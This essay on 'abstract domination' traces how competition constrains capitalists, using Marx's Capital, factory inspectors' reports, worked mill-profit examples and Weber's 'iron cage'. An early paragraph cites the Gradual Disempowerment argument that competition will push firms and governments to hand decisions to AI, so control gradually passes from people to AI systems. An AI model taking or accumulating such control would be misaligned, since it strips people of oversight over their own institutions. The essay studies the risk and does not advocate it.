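# Abstract domination by capital as a precedent for structures that rule their rulers

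## What it means for a structure to rule the people at its top

Abstract domination is a term from social theory for compulsion that comes from impersonal arrangements, such as markets, rather than from any particular person or group. The historian Moishe Postone gave it that name in the late twentieth century, but the idea is older. Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that free competition forces the laws of capitalist production on every individual capitalist from outside. About forty years later, Max Weber described the modern economy as a casing hard as steel around everyone born into it. Both meant this compulsion to apply to the rich as well as the poor.

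The owner of a firm hires and dismisses people, sets their hours and decides what the firm makes. Hundreds of people may arrange their lives around those decisions. Yet the owner may be unable to run the firm differently and still keep it, because a rival who does the more profitable thing will take its customers. The owner seems to have power over others without being free to choose how to use it.

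A claim about artificial intelligence has made this old puzzle current. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and governments will hand more and more of their work and decisions to AI systems, because those that hold back will lose to rivals that don't. Control could then pass gradually from people, including the owners, to the AI systems.

The puzzle is much less odd once "power" is defined. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says that people have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it happens. An owner can therefore, without contradiction, have power over some outcomes and lack it over others. A mill owner can determine whether her mill stops at six this evening, but not whether the other mills in the district stop at six, or whether a mill that stops at six will still be in business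 in five years.

Here, a structure is the lasting set of rules, positions and resources within which people act, including who owns what, who owes money to whom, what contracts require and what rivals charge. Young (2004), in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, a study of sweatshops, describes structural processes that make some actions possible and rewarding while blocking others. No one has to have designed these processes. A constraint is anything that removes an option or makes it less attractive, and most constraints are ordinary.

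Domination is a stronger term than constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the core idea as unconstrained and unjust social power, which lets agents or systems control the conditions in which others act. Bad weather, for example, constrains a farmer but does not dominate him. Philosophers still dispute whether a market can dominate anyone, or whether domination requires a dominator. That question can stay open for now, because "a structure rules its rulers" is shorthand for the claim that the people at the top must act in a certain way to keep their positions, and none of them can change that alone.

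### Two mills

Suppose that two cotton mills, Upper Mill and Lower Mill, sell yarn in the same town. Each can run a ten-hour or a twelve-hour day and makes one bale an hour. Each mill pays wages by the day, whatever its length, so its costs apart from raw cotton are 200 shillings a day either way. The price of yarn, net of raw cotton, falls as the mills make more, from 30 shillings a bale when they make 20 bales a day between them to 26 when they make 22 and 22 when they make 24.

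If both mills run ten hours, each sells ten bales at 30 shillings a bale, takes in 300 shillings and makes a profit of 100. If only Upper runs twelve hours, the price falls to 26 shillings. Upper then sells twelve bales, takes in 312 and makes a profit of 112, while Lower sells ten bales and makes only 60. If both run twelve hours, the price falls to 22 shillings, and each mill sells twelve bales, takes in 264 and makes a profit of 64.

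| Daily profit in shillings | Lower runs 10 hours | Lower runs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Upper runs 10 hours | Upper 100, Lower 100 | Upper 60, Lower 112 |
| Upper runs 12 hours | Upper 112, Lower 60 | Upper 64, Lower 64 |

Upper's owner does not know what Lower will do, but gains from a longer day either way. If Lower stays at ten hours, the longer day raises Upper's profit from 100 to 112. If Lower has already gone to twelve, following it raises Upper's profit from 60 to 64. Lower's owner faces the same choice, so both lengthen the day, and each firm's profit falls from 100 to 64. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

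The mill hands fare worse than the owners, working two more hours for the same pay. The buyers of yarn benefit, getting 24 bales at 22 shillings instead of 20 at 30. So not everyone loses, even in this small example, and an agreement among owners to keep hours short looks much like a cartel to customers.

### What "no choice" can mean

The table shows that the longer day is more profitable. Whether anyone has to adopt it depends on how much profit a mill needs to stay open, which the table doesn't include.

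Suppose each mill owes its lenders 62 shillings a day. Once Lower has gone to twelve hours, Upper clears 60 on a ten-hour day and goes under, while on a twelve-hour day it clears 64 and just survives. Its owner is compelled to run the longer day, in the sense that refusing would mean no longer being a mill owner. If the debt is 40 shillings instead, Upper still clears 60 on a ten-hour day and has 20 left after paying its lenders, so the shorter day costs its owner 4 shillings. The table is the same in both cases, but an owner who says "I have no choice" is telling the truth only when the debt is 62 shillings.

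The first owner to lengthen the working day did so out of temptation. While both mills ran ten hours, each cleared 100 shillings, a comfortable sum even with a debt of 62, and that owner ran longer to make an extra 12. One trade can therefore contain both owners who act from greed and owners who are forced to follow them. John Fielden, a cotton spinner and Member of Parliament who wanted shorter hours, described this in his 1836 pamphlet *The Curse of the Factory System*. He blamed the "avarice of masters" for the long day, and wrote that owners who wanted a shorter one had "no alternative but to conform more or less to the prevailing practice" or leave the trade.

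The government's factory inspectors, whose reports Marx used as evidence, found many owners breaking the law simply because the profit tempted them. After Parliament had limited the working day, some owners started their engines a quarter of an hour early and cut minutes from meals. One report put the gain at 340 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year. According to another, the fines were so small that for many owners the profit was "a greater temptation than they can resist". But temptation is hard to distinguish from compulsion. In the slump of 1857–58 the inspector Leonard Horner counted 122 mills in his district that their owners had given up, yet illegal overwork continued. Horner blamed unscrupulous men in search of extra profit, but some of them may well have been trying to avoid losing their own mills. An observer would need to see the owners' accounts to tell who was tempted and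 who was compelled, since both would behave the same way.

Being harmed is also different from being compelled. Both owners finish 36 shillings a day poorer, but this doesn't prove that something forced them, because with a debt of 40 they could have stayed on ten hours and did not. An owner can also gain from being compelled, since one whom rivals push into the longer day may outlast them and finish with the whole market. Marx noticed that overwork ought to damage employers too, because it wears people out early and raises the cost of replacing them, so capital's own interest would seem to favour a day of normal length. He thought this did little to restrain employers because they could usually count on a surplus of fresh hands, so no single employer had to pay for the damage.

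The remaining power is the power to change the rules. In 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent a petition that Marx quotes. They deplored the overwork of children, declared that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent it, and asked for a law. The numbers for the two mills support their claim. If the owners agree to ten hours, each can still gain by cheating, and gains most (12 shillings, against 4) when the other keeps his word.

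Marx later added a case from Blackburn, where manufacturers did agree to shorten working time for a fixed period that ended in 1871. The wealthier firms used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

A law that binds both mills to ten hours gives each owner 100 shillings, and neither has to trust the other. For the law to work, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the 12 shillings an owner can gain by cheating. If inspectors catch one offence in ten, the fine must be more than 120 shillings. If it is lower, an owner can gain by running the longer day, which is roughly what the factory inspectors found. The mills still compete under a working law. The preface to *A History Of Factory Legislation* describes cotton spinning as a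 trade in which common rules had closed the "downward way", so that firms could compete only on the upward one.

A legal limit on competition applies only where the legislature has authority. Young reports that when critics press the governments of poor countries about sweatshops, the governments answer that they must compete with other poor countries for investment and so must keep taxes and regulation light. These governments face the same dilemma as the mill owners, but no parliament has authority over them.

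### Three questions

Claims that a structure rules the people in charge of it tend to be sweeping. They are easier to test when broken into three questions: who is compelled, by what mechanism, and how much freedom they have to act otherwise.

Saying that capital dominates everyone usually overlooks differences in how it constrains them. A mill hand who refuses to work the twelve-hour day may go hungry, while an owner who refuses to impose it may lose the mill and live on whatever it sells for. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* likens capitalism to a prison in which the gaolers are also constrained, though differently from the prisoners. Hired managers are in a third position, since shareholders can replace a manager who refuses and the firm carries on as before.

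Explaining how a structure rules the people at its top means saying what happens to someone who refuses to do what it requires, and who or what causes it. If an owner shortens the working day, lenders may call in a loan, or customers may move to a cheaper seller until the owner runs out of money. Or perhaps little would happen, and owners keep the day long because they all believe they would suffer for shortening it. The difference matters in practice because argument can change owners' beliefs but can't protect them from real debts or lost sales.

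Slack is the room an actor has to depart from the competitive choice and still survive in its position. With a debt of 40 shillings, Upper Mill had 20 shillings of slack; with a debt of 62, it had none. Slack is rarely this easy to measure in real cases. Fielden gives figures for his own mills, which belonged to one of the largest cotton firms in England. They never worked more than 71 hours a week before the Factory Act that preceded the one of 1833, then 69, and after 1833 they worked 67.5 for adults. Even 67.5 hours is more than eleven hours a day over a six-day week, and Fielden went on to steer the Ten Hours Act through the Commons in 1847. This suggests strong competitive pressure on an unwilling employer. But his phrase "more or less" shows that he conceded some slack, and an employer is hardly a neutral witness to his own constraints. His account is more credible because he spent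 years trying to bring about a law that would bind him too. An owner who says he is compelled but fights the law that would remove the compulsion is harder to believe, unless the law would leave foreign rivals free.

Slack also varies from one decision to another, so an owner with little choice about wages can still have plenty of choice in how to treat workers. Young accepts that many sweatshop owners operate close to insolvency and have few options on wages, but not that competition can excuse beating workers or refusing them bathroom breaks.

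### Marx's vocabulary

The arithmetic so far doesn't depend on Marx's economics, but his account of the mechanism does, and he uses a few words in unfamiliar senses.

Marx treats capital as a process that must continue, in which someone uses money or goods to get more money. Coins in a chest are wealth, but they become capital when their owner spends them on cotton, machines and wages, sells the yarn at a profit, and does it again. Marx quotes the Sandersons, a firm of steelmakers, who defended night work by arguing that expensive machinery would otherwise lie idle half the time. He comments that the machinery stops being capital and becomes a pure loss to them as soon as it stops absorbing labour.

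Value is the social form that wealth takes where people produce for sale, as distinct from usefulness or the quantity of useful things. Its measure is socially necessary labour time, the time a good requires with the normal methods and effort of the period. If most mills need two hours of labour for a length of yarn and a badly run one needs three, the yarn still has the value of two hours, and the third hour earns nothing. The methods of other firms therefore set a standard for an owner who may never have seen the inside of their mills.

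In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value workers add beyond that of their wages. He supposes that a worker needs six hours to produce the equivalent of a day's wage. A seven-hour day then yields one hour of surplus, a nine-hour day three and a twelve-hour day six, or 16⅔, 50 and 100 per cent of those six necessary hours. On the same assumption, the move from ten hours to twelve in the two mills raises the surplus from four hours to six.

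This is in tension with the table, in which both owners lose when both lengthen the day. Marx's sum assumes that the extra yarn sells at its value, while in the table the extra yarn lowers the price. So whether the long day hurts owners as a group depends on the market, not on rivalry alone. Taken by itself, Marx's sum also implies that an owner who kept to ten hours would earn less than his rivals but be no worse off than before. He is compelled to lengthen the day only if his rivals' extra gain threatens his own business, and in Marx's theory competition makes it a threat.

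## Marx on how competition compels capitalists, 1857–1873

In chapter 12 of *Capital*, Marx shows how a capitalist who gains from a better method of production, rather than a longer working day, threatens his rivals. Marx calculates the profits of the first manufacturer to adopt the method. His figures can also be used to calculate the losses of a manufacturer who refuses to adopt it, though he does not do this himself.

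### From twelve articles to twenty-four

In Marx's example an hour of labour adds sixpence of value, so a twelve-hour day adds six shillings (a shilling is twelve pence). A worker makes twelve articles in that day. Making each one uses up sixpence worth of materials and tools, and the labour adds another sixpence, so it sells for a shilling. The wage is five shillings a day, and the employer keeps the sixth shilling as surplus value.

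One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. The labour still adds six shillings, now spread over twice as many articles, so by his own standard each has a value of ninepence. The article remains worth a shilling on the market because the other makers still need the old time, and socially necessary labour time sets the value. He could charge a shilling and make an extra threepence on each, but Marx supposes that he drops the price to tenpence to find buyers for twice as many articles. The 24 articles bring in 20 shillings. Materials and tools take twelve and the wage takes five, which leaves a surplus of three shillings, triple what it was before, while the worker puts in the same hours for the same pay.

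If a rival still using the old method keeps his price at a shilling, his customers can buy the same article elsewhere for tenpence. If he matches the lower price, the twelve articles each worker makes in a day bring in ten shillings. Materials cost six shillings and the wage five, so he loses one. Once most makers have switched to the new method, the price falls to ninepence and his loss doubles.

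| Price of one article | Old method, per worker per day | New method, per worker per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pence | gains 1 shilling | gains 7 shillings, if all 24 sell |
| 10 pence | loses 1 shilling | gains 3 shillings |
| 9 pence | loses 2 shillings | gains 1 shilling |

At a price of ninepence, the makers who switched again get one shilling of surplus value per worker per day, as they did before. Marx concludes that the extra surplus value disappears once the method is in general use. The same law of value that gave the first maker his extra surplus value acts on his competitors as a "coercive law of competition".

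As with the two mills, the first owner is tempted to make the improvement and the others are then compelled to follow. The outcome is milder for the owners as a group, since they end with the same profit they started with. Buyers pay a quarter less. But no owner can stop there, because any of them may soon find another improvement. Postone later built much of his theory on this return to the starting point.

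Employers as a group make a lasting gain only if the cheaper article is something workers live on. If the price of necessities falls so far that a day's wage drops from five shillings to three, every employer's surplus rises from one shilling to three. Marx adds that a capitalist who finds a cheaper way to make shirts wants the extra profit on them and need not be aiming at the general fall in wages, which is a by-product.

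The example leaves out some ways a maker with the old method could stay in business. If he sells at tenpence, he could cut the wage to four shillings and break even. Marx admits that such cuts matter a good deal in practice, but excludes them here by assuming that everything, labour included, sells at its full value. The maker could also lengthen the day. Each article leaves him fourpence after materials, so he needs fifteen articles to cover a five-shilling wage, which takes fifteen hours at one an hour. A better method in one workshop can therefore lengthen the day in another that can't afford it. But both measures come at the workers' expense and soon reach their limits. If the price fell to ninepence, he would need a twenty-hour day.

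### Growing in order to survive

The new method in chapter 12 costs nothing to introduce, but new methods usually require money. In chapter 24, *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, Marx explains where that money comes from. A spinner starts with £10,000, spends four-fifths of it on cotton and machinery and the rest on wages, and makes a surplus of £2,000 in a year. If he reinvests the £2,000, it brings in another £400 a year, and reinvesting the £400 brings in another £80. Accumulation is Marx's name for reinvesting surplus value as capital.

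The spinner could instead spend the £2,000 on himself and still have his £10,000, but Marx argues that he can't do this for long. As production develops, a given business needs more and more capital, and competition compels the owner to keep extending his capital "in order to preserve it". A mill that was large enough ten years ago may be too small to pay for the machines its rivals now use.

How much this leaves the owner to spend depends on how fast the necessary size grows, and Marx gives no figure. Suppose that the smallest spinning business able to match the going price needs 5 per cent more capital each year. The spinner must reinvest £500 of his first £2,000 and can spend £1,500. If the necessary capital grows by 20 per cent a year, he must reinvest all of it and has nothing to live on. He must grow to survive in both cases, but he has slack only in the first. Credit would loosen the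 limit, but it would also give a lender the power to close him down.

This is the setting for Marx's description of the capitalist as "personified capital". A miser also wants wealth without limit, but in the miser, according to *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, the passion is a personal quirk. In the capitalist it is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is "but one of the wheels". This is a claim about what explains an owner's conduct. If a generous man inherits the mill from a greedy one, and the mill has no slack, he must reinvest much as his predecessor did or lose it. An observer could predict what he will do from his position, without knowing his character. (Whether this also excuses him is another matter, which Marx touched on in his preface.)

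Within a page or two, Marx weakens his image of the capitalist as a wheel. The owner alone divides the surplus between his business and his household, and Marx calls this division "his deliberate act". As capitalists grow richer, they stop being mere incarnations of capital and come to see saving as a sacrifice of pleasure. Marx describes the owner's "Faustian conflict" between accumulation and enjoyment, alluding to the scholar in Goethe's play who complains of two souls in his breast. This conflict sets the owner apart from a wheel, since he could be torn between two uses of his profit only if he were able to choose either.

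Marx takes his evidence from an account of Manchester that a Dr Aikin published in 1795. The town's first manufacturers lived like misers and spent less than the interest on their capital. Early in the eighteenth century, neighbours shook their heads at a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine, and no one in business kept a carriage until 1758. Luxury spread in the last thirty years of the century, and the trade reached every part of Europe.

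Spending and accumulation thus grew together, which would be odd if every pound an owner spent at home endangered the firm. Marx gives two explanations. One is that profits had grown enough for owners to spend more without holding back the business. The other is that a certain amount of extravagance had become "a business necessity", because a show of wealth helped an owner to get credit. But if thrift and luxury both count as obedience to capital, as the second explanation implies, no way of living could count against the claim that capital rules its owners. The first explanation is easier to test, and it implies that the pressure to reinvest was severe for small makers starting out and much weaker for established ones.

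### What the manufacturers asked Parliament for

In chapter 10 Marx supports his sentence about "external coercive laws" with a footnote on the Staffordshire potters' petition of 1863 and the Blackburn agreement that ended in 1871. The potters asked a government commission on child employment for a law, and after the commission's first report Parliament brought the earthenware trade under the Factory Acts.

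The petition is weaker evidence of compulsion than it looks, however, because the potters owned "extensive" works. A large firm can often do without child labour more easily than a small one, so a law might have helped the 26 firms against their smaller rivals even if nothing had compelled them to employ children. The petition is about equally consistent with compulsion, pity for the children and business interest.

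Marx rightly thought Blackburn "much more striking". The owners there had agreed to shorter hours because raw cotton had become expensive, and Marx mentions no cheating. He doesn't explain how the wealthier firms grew at the expense of the small ones. But the wealthier firms spun as well as wove, and a firm that spins its own yarn presumably suffers less from a yarn shortage than a weaver who has to buy it. So an agreement can ruin some of its members even while everyone keeps to it, if the members start out unequal. The small employers offered to pay for their own workers' campaign for a nine-hour day, which is better evidence than any petition because it would have cost them money.

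Not every owner was in this position, since most manufacturers fought the factory laws for decades. In his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* Marx describes the normal working day as a law that the state imposed on capital, and the history in chapter 10 of *Capital* supports this. Between 1802 and 1833 Parliament passed five labour laws but voted no money to enforce them. The Act of 1833 limited children under 13 to eight hours a day and young people under 18 to twelve. Manufacturers campaigned to lower the age limit for children, and in 1835 the government proposed reducing it to 12, but the Commons refused. Many owners also moved children and young people in and out of the mill in constantly changing shifts, known as relays, so that no inspector could tell how long anyone had worked.

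The fight grew fiercer after the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which applied to women and young people. According to Marx, during a slump employers cut wages by at least a quarter wherever they could, then circulated petitions in which workers complained of the Act. Some signatories told the inspectors that they would have lost their jobs if they had not signed. The inspector Leonard Horner had more than 10,000 men questioned in 181 factories, and about 70 per cent of them preferred ten hours. Most of those working overtime said they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would take their places if they refused. Workers therefore faced the same kind of compulsion from competition with one another.

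Owners then went back to relays, and local magistrates let them. In Stockport a cotton spinner named Eskrigge asked the inspector to approve a relay scheme, and the inspector refused. A few months later another spinner was tried for running an identical scheme. Eskrigge and two other cotton spinners were among the four magistrates who heard the case. They acquitted the other spinner, and Eskrigge then adopted the scheme in his own mill. Horner tried ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one. By the spring of 1849, 114 mills in his territory were working in shifts, usually for 13½ hours a day. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the wording of the law did not forbid relays, whatever Parliament had meant.

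Marx takes most of this from the reports of inspectors, who had spent years fighting these owners in court. Even allowing for that, it is hard to believe the owners were eager for Parliament to protect them from one another's competition. They may have been unable to shorten the working day individually, but as magistrates and petitioners they had considerable power over the rules, and many used it to keep the day long.

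Some mill owners may have been under pressure from foreign competition. Owners defended relays as the only way to keep Britain's industrial lead under a ten-hour law, and an inspector reported in 1855 that Prussian factory hands, whose hours Parliament could not limit, worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. But the ruin that owners had predicted did not come. Marx reports that the regulated industries grew remarkably between 1853 and 1860, and that owners who had fought the law now boasted of the contrast with trades still outside it. Free trade contributed to this growth, so the boom doesn't prove that shorter hours cost the owners nothing. But it shows that they had more room to shorten hours than they had said, or perhaps than they had believed. Some were lying. Silk manufacturers won an exemption in 1833 by insisting that they could never find enough children over 13,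 and an investigation later found this to be false.

The simpler explanation is that long hours were profitable. Marx's own theory implies this, since a longer day raises surplus value even when every mill adopts it. On this view, competition stopped any single owner from giving up the long hours that owners as a group wanted to keep.

The owners who supported the law tended to be those whose rivals could run their mills longer. Before 1844, owners who obeyed the Act of 1833 complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it. Around 1850, mill owners in country districts, who could not find enough workers to run relays, protested that the law differed from one parish to the next. Marx comments that capital's first birthright is "equal exploitation of labour-power by all capitalists". The compromise of August 1850 brought owners close to that equality. Women and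 young people would work 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturdays, between the same fixed times in every mill, which ended relays.

This pattern is good evidence that rivals constrained individual owners, but poor evidence that owners as a class wanted to be freed from that constraint, because the main push for the laws came from people who weren't competing to sell yarn. Factory workers had made the Ten Hours Bill their chief economic demand, and Tory politicians voted for it partly in revenge on the manufacturers, who had just helped to abolish the grain tariffs that kept up landowners' rents.

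### Ruled by abstractions

Ten years before *Capital*, Marx made a much broader claim in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he filled in 1857–58 and never published. He wrote that "individuals are now ruled by abstractions, whereas earlier they depended on one another". A medieval serf depended on a particular lord. In a society where nearly everyone produces for sale, people depend on prices and market conditions that no one in particular sets. Marx calls the older condition personal dependence and the newer one objective dependence, in which a person carries his social power "in his pocket" as money.

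Marx says that the abstractions are only the theoretical expression of material relations, by which he means the relations people form by buying, selling and producing. People created these relations, but each person encounters them as a fact, much like the weather. He notes that merchants try to regain some control by circulating price lists and sending telegrams. A merchant who knows the price of cotton in another city can adjust to it more easily, but the adjustments of many merchants move the price again without any of them deciding what it will be.

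Objective dependence differs from competitive compulsion, the pressure to do what rivals do because those who don't will fail. A maker with no rivals escapes that pressure but is still objectively dependent, because he has to sell his goods for money before he can eat. A worker is dependent in the same way, with only labour to sell. The claim about abstractions therefore covers more people than the claim about competition, but it explains less about what any of them will do. The example of the 24 articles implies that a maker selling at tenpence must switch methods or lose a shilling a day per worker, whereas the claim about abstractions implies only that he must sell something to someone.

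Marx also wrote in the *Grundrisse* that one person may by chance get on top of these relations, but that the mass of people cannot do so without destroying them. A spinner's assistant might save enough to open a mill, but if every assistant in Lancashire did so, no one would be left to work in the mills. Marx did not think that this impersonal rule was neutral between classes. In the same passage he wrote that the ruling classes use every means they have to spread the belief that these relations are permanent.

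### Does competition cause the pressure or pass it on?

Competition plays a smaller part in Marx's theory than the examples suggest. In the seventh notebook of the *Grundrisse*, he says that competition "executes the inner laws of capital" and makes them compulsory for each firm, but "does not invent them". He was objecting to Adam Smith's explanation of falling profits by the growing competition among capitals. Marx, following Ricardo, replied that competition can level profits between trades but can lower the average only if something else is already pushing it down.

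Palermo (2017) builds a reading on this point in *Competition*, in which competition enforces capital's laws and divides profit among firms. On this reading, the profit itself comes from unpaid labour, which capital as a whole extracts from workers as a whole. The economist Ernest Mandel gives competition a bigger role in *The Laws of Motion of the Capitalist Mode of Production* (1990). He argues that competition compels capitalists to accumulate, and that without it "the fire of growth would burn out".

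Mandel and Palermo both hold that capital cannot exist without competition, so neither would expect capitalism to go on growing as before if firms had no rivals. They disagree about where an explanation should begin. Mandel thinks rivalry between firms is enough to explain why an owner reinvests. Palermo would say that rivalry explains why a particular owner reinvests, but that only the nature of capital explains why firms compete over profit rather than craftsmanship or honour.

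### Which claims need the labour theory of value

The compulsion on the maker of twelve articles does not depend on any theory of value. His expenses are enough to show it. An article costs him elevenpence with the old method, six for materials and five in wages, and eightpence-halfpenny with the new one. Once the price drops below elevenpence, anyone still using the old method loses money. This holds whether the saving is in labour, fuel or rent, and whether labour time or supply and demand sets the price. The argument of chapter 24 does not depend on a theory of value either, since it requires only that the minimum size of a competitive firm keeps rising.

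Other parts of the example do depend on the theory that labour time determines value. Marx gets a final price of ninepence because he assumes that a day's labour adds six shillings of value whatever it produces. An economist who rejects this would still expect the innovator's extra profit to shrink as others copied the method, but the price might settle elsewhere above eightpence-halfpenny, depending on the cost of the new equipment, the number of makers entering the trade and the level of demand. The claim that profit is unpaid labour also depends on the theory, as does Palermo's view that competition only distributes an existing surplus.

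The claim that abstractions rule people also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that anyone who lives by selling depends on prices that no one controls. A reader can accept this while thinking Marx was wrong about what determines prices. The stronger version comes from the *Grundrisse*, where exchange value is labour time in another form, so the abstraction that rules people is ultimately the time their work is supposed to take. This version holds only if labour time does in fact govern exchange.

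## Weber's iron cage and the dispute over what drives it, 1904–1932

Marx's spinner reinvests his surplus because a mill that stops growing will soon be too small to compete. This explains why he carries on, but not why anyone began to save and reinvest before rivals made it necessary. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), the German sociologist and economist Max Weber looked for the answer in religion. Unlike Marx, he also came to believe that large organisations would compel people no matter who owned them, and that abolishing private ownership would make this worse.

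### From a calling to a compulsion

Weber argued that people do not naturally want to earn as much as they can. His example is a farm labourer who mows 2½ acres a day at one mark an acre. When the employer raises the rate to 1¼ marks to speed up the harvest, the man mows only two acres, which earns him the same 2½ marks. Weber called this attitude traditionalism. Many merchants shared it, and the medieval church taught that pursuing money for its own sake was shameful.

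In Weber's account, the change began with the idea of a calling (*Beruf* in German), a task in life that God sets for each person. Martin Luther took it to mean that believers should stay where God had put them. The English Puritans made it more demanding. Many of them followed John Calvin's doctrine that God had already chosen whom to save and that nothing people did could alter the choice. Believers could still look for signs that they were among the chosen, and steady, methodical work came to seem the surest sign.

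The preacher Richard Baxter set out the practical rules. Wasting time was the deadliest of sins, and so was sleeping longer than health required, which meant eight hours at most. Even the rich had to work. If God showed someone a lawful way to earn more, they had a duty to take it and not to spend the proceeds on idle pleasure. People who must earn all they can but may not enjoy it will accumulate capital, through what Weber calls an "ascetic compulsion to save". Unlike Marx's spinner, Baxter's reader would have reinvested even without competitors.

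Wealth then weakened the religious belief that had helped to produce it. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, worried that religion made people hard-working and frugal, which made them rich, and that riches made them worldly. By the time Benjamin Franklin was telling young tradesmen that time is money, the duty to earn no longer depended on theology. By 1905, Weber thought, the economy could run without even the sense of duty: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." In his view, machine production now determined how everyone born into this economic order lived, and might continue to until the coal ran out.

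The evidence for the religious origin is suggestive at best. Weber conceded that no one could measure how much capital Puritan thrift had created. His most interesting case is colonial America. Preachers, craftsmen and small farmers founded the New England colonies for religious reasons, yet by 1632 people were already complaining of calculating profit-seekers there. Large capitalists founded some of the southern colonies as business ventures, and capitalism developed much less in them. But the two regions also differed in climate, crops and their use of slaves, so the comparison is weak evidence. The last step of the argument doesn't depend on the religious origin, because an economy can force people to work methodically however they first learned to.

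### The end of a leisurely trade

Weber describes the modern economy as an "immense cosmos" that each person is born into and cannot change alone. A manufacturer who keeps breaking its rules will lose his business as surely as a worker who cannot adapt will lose his job.

Weber illustrates this with the textile trade in parts of continental Europe before about 1850. A merchant known as a putter-out bought cloth from peasants who wove it at home, and sold it to middlemen. He worked perhaps five or six hours a day, got on well with his competitors and spent a long time at the tavern each day. Then a young man from one of these merchant families went out to the villages, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them closely. He visited customers in person, adapted the cloth to their wishes and sold large quantities at low prices. The other merchants had to do the same or go out of business.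 Often no new machinery was involved. In several cases Weber knew of, the change started with a few thousand in capital borrowed from relatives.

This is much like Marx's example of the 24 articles, but Weber pays more attention to the period before competition intensified. The merchants already used capital, kept proper accounts and traded for profit, yet they put little pressure on one another until one of them stopped accepting the customary profit. If Weber is right, private ownership and markets make competitive compulsion possible but do not guarantee it. The story is a composite, however. Weber asks his readers to "imagine" the old routine, and names no town or firm. A Marxist could also reply that growing markets would eventually have led somebody to break the custom.

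Once the new habits exist, competition preserves them by removing the people who lack them. But Weber saw that a way of life must first arise somewhere, and among whole groups rather than a few odd individuals, before selection can spread it. He thought religion could explain how it arose.

### A cage or a shell?

The phrase "iron cage" comes largely from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who translated the book in 1930. Baxter had written that the care for possessions should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak that he can throw off at any moment. In Parsons's English, fate turned the cloak into an iron cage. Weber's words were *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which Baehr translates as "a shell as hard as steel" in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"* (2001).

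In 1975 Parsons said he did not remember thinking of John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678), in which a man sits in an iron cage of despair, when he chose the phrase "iron cage". Four years later he said he was fairly sure he had looked the book up. Löwy (2006), in *Marx, Weber and the Critique of Capitalism*, thinks Weber himself probably borrowed the image from Bunyan. Baehr's evidence suggests he did not, since Weber could easily have written *eiserner Käfig* ("iron cage") but chose other words.

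More importantly, Baehr points out that a cage takes away a prisoner's freedom but otherwise leaves him as he was, while a shell is part of the creature that lives in it. Bunyan's prisoner is miserable, but the people Weber feared would inhabit the future were narrow specialists, pleased with themselves and convinced that no earlier civilization had risen so high.

The choice of image affects what one would expect if competition eased, because Parsons's cage leaves out how capitalism "educates and selects" the people it needs, as *The Protestant Ethic* puts it. A mill owner who wants a ten-hour day but can't afford one is in a cage, and a law that also bound his rivals would free him. The businessmen Weber knew had no such wish. He thought their most truthful explanation for never stopping would be that continuous work had become a necessary part of their lives. Weber (1909), in *Max Weber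 on Social "Bureaucratization"*, a speech to a conference in Vienna, described workers in the same condition, who felt like small cogs in a machine and asked only how to become bigger ones. Relief from competition might change very little for such people, at least for a generation.

### Masterless slavery

Weber (1918) returned to the employer's position in his lecture *Socialism*, where he imagined workers asking for higher pay in a fiercely competitive trade. In nine cases out of ten, he said, the employer could open his books and show them that it was impossible. If he paid each worker even slightly more than his competitor did, the shareholders would get no profit and the bank would refuse him credit. Weber thought this was often true. His figure of nine in ten is a guess, and he showed no accounts to support it. But he did identify who would stop the generous employer, which the image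 of a cage does not.

A slave or a serf could hold a particular master responsible for his fate. A factory worker's employer can point to a competitor and a bank that are under pressure themselves. In *Economy and Society*, the treatise he left unfinished at his death in 1920, Weber called this condition "masterless slavery". It resembles Marx's objective dependence, in which people depend on prices rather than lords, but Weber emphasises that the worker is still subject to command, even though there is no longer a person who can be held responsible for it.

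Weber may have exaggerated how impersonal markets are. *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic* argues that he did not apply this view consistently, and that the actual trading he described fits a different model. The textile story supports the criticism, since by Weber's own account the newcomer could not have succeeded without the personal confidence of his customers and workmen.

### Organisations with nothing to sell

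Weber and Marx agree on most of what binds an employer, but they disagree about organisations that don't support themselves by selling anything. Weber used "rationalization" to mean the spread of calculation, rules and efficient procedure through all areas of life. It advances mainly through bureaucracy, by which he meant administration by trained, salaried officials who work from files, each with fixed responsibilities and a superior. Both states and large firms have bureaucracies.

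Socialists argued that workers depend on capitalists because they do not own the tools they work with. Weber replied that hardly anyone in a modern organisation owns their tools. Medieval knights brought their own horses and armour, and professors once bought their own books and apparatus. Now the state owns soldiers' weapons and food, and laboratory assistants may use the instruments only on the institute's terms. In *Parliament and Government in Germany*, written in 1917, Weber called the modern state an organisation in exactly the same sense as a factory.

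This dependence extends to the people in charge. Weber located real rule in the daily work of administration, which officials carry out, rather than in monarchs' pronouncements or parliamentary speeches. A minister can give any order, but its result depends on people who know the files. He has to rely on his own subordinates, while Marx's factory owner is constrained by the need to keep up with rivals.

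### What each predicts

The dispute is over whether the compulsion comes from the need to turn money into more money or from the calculation and rules found in any large organisation. Private firms have both, so the cases that can help settle the dispute are organisations without a private owner.

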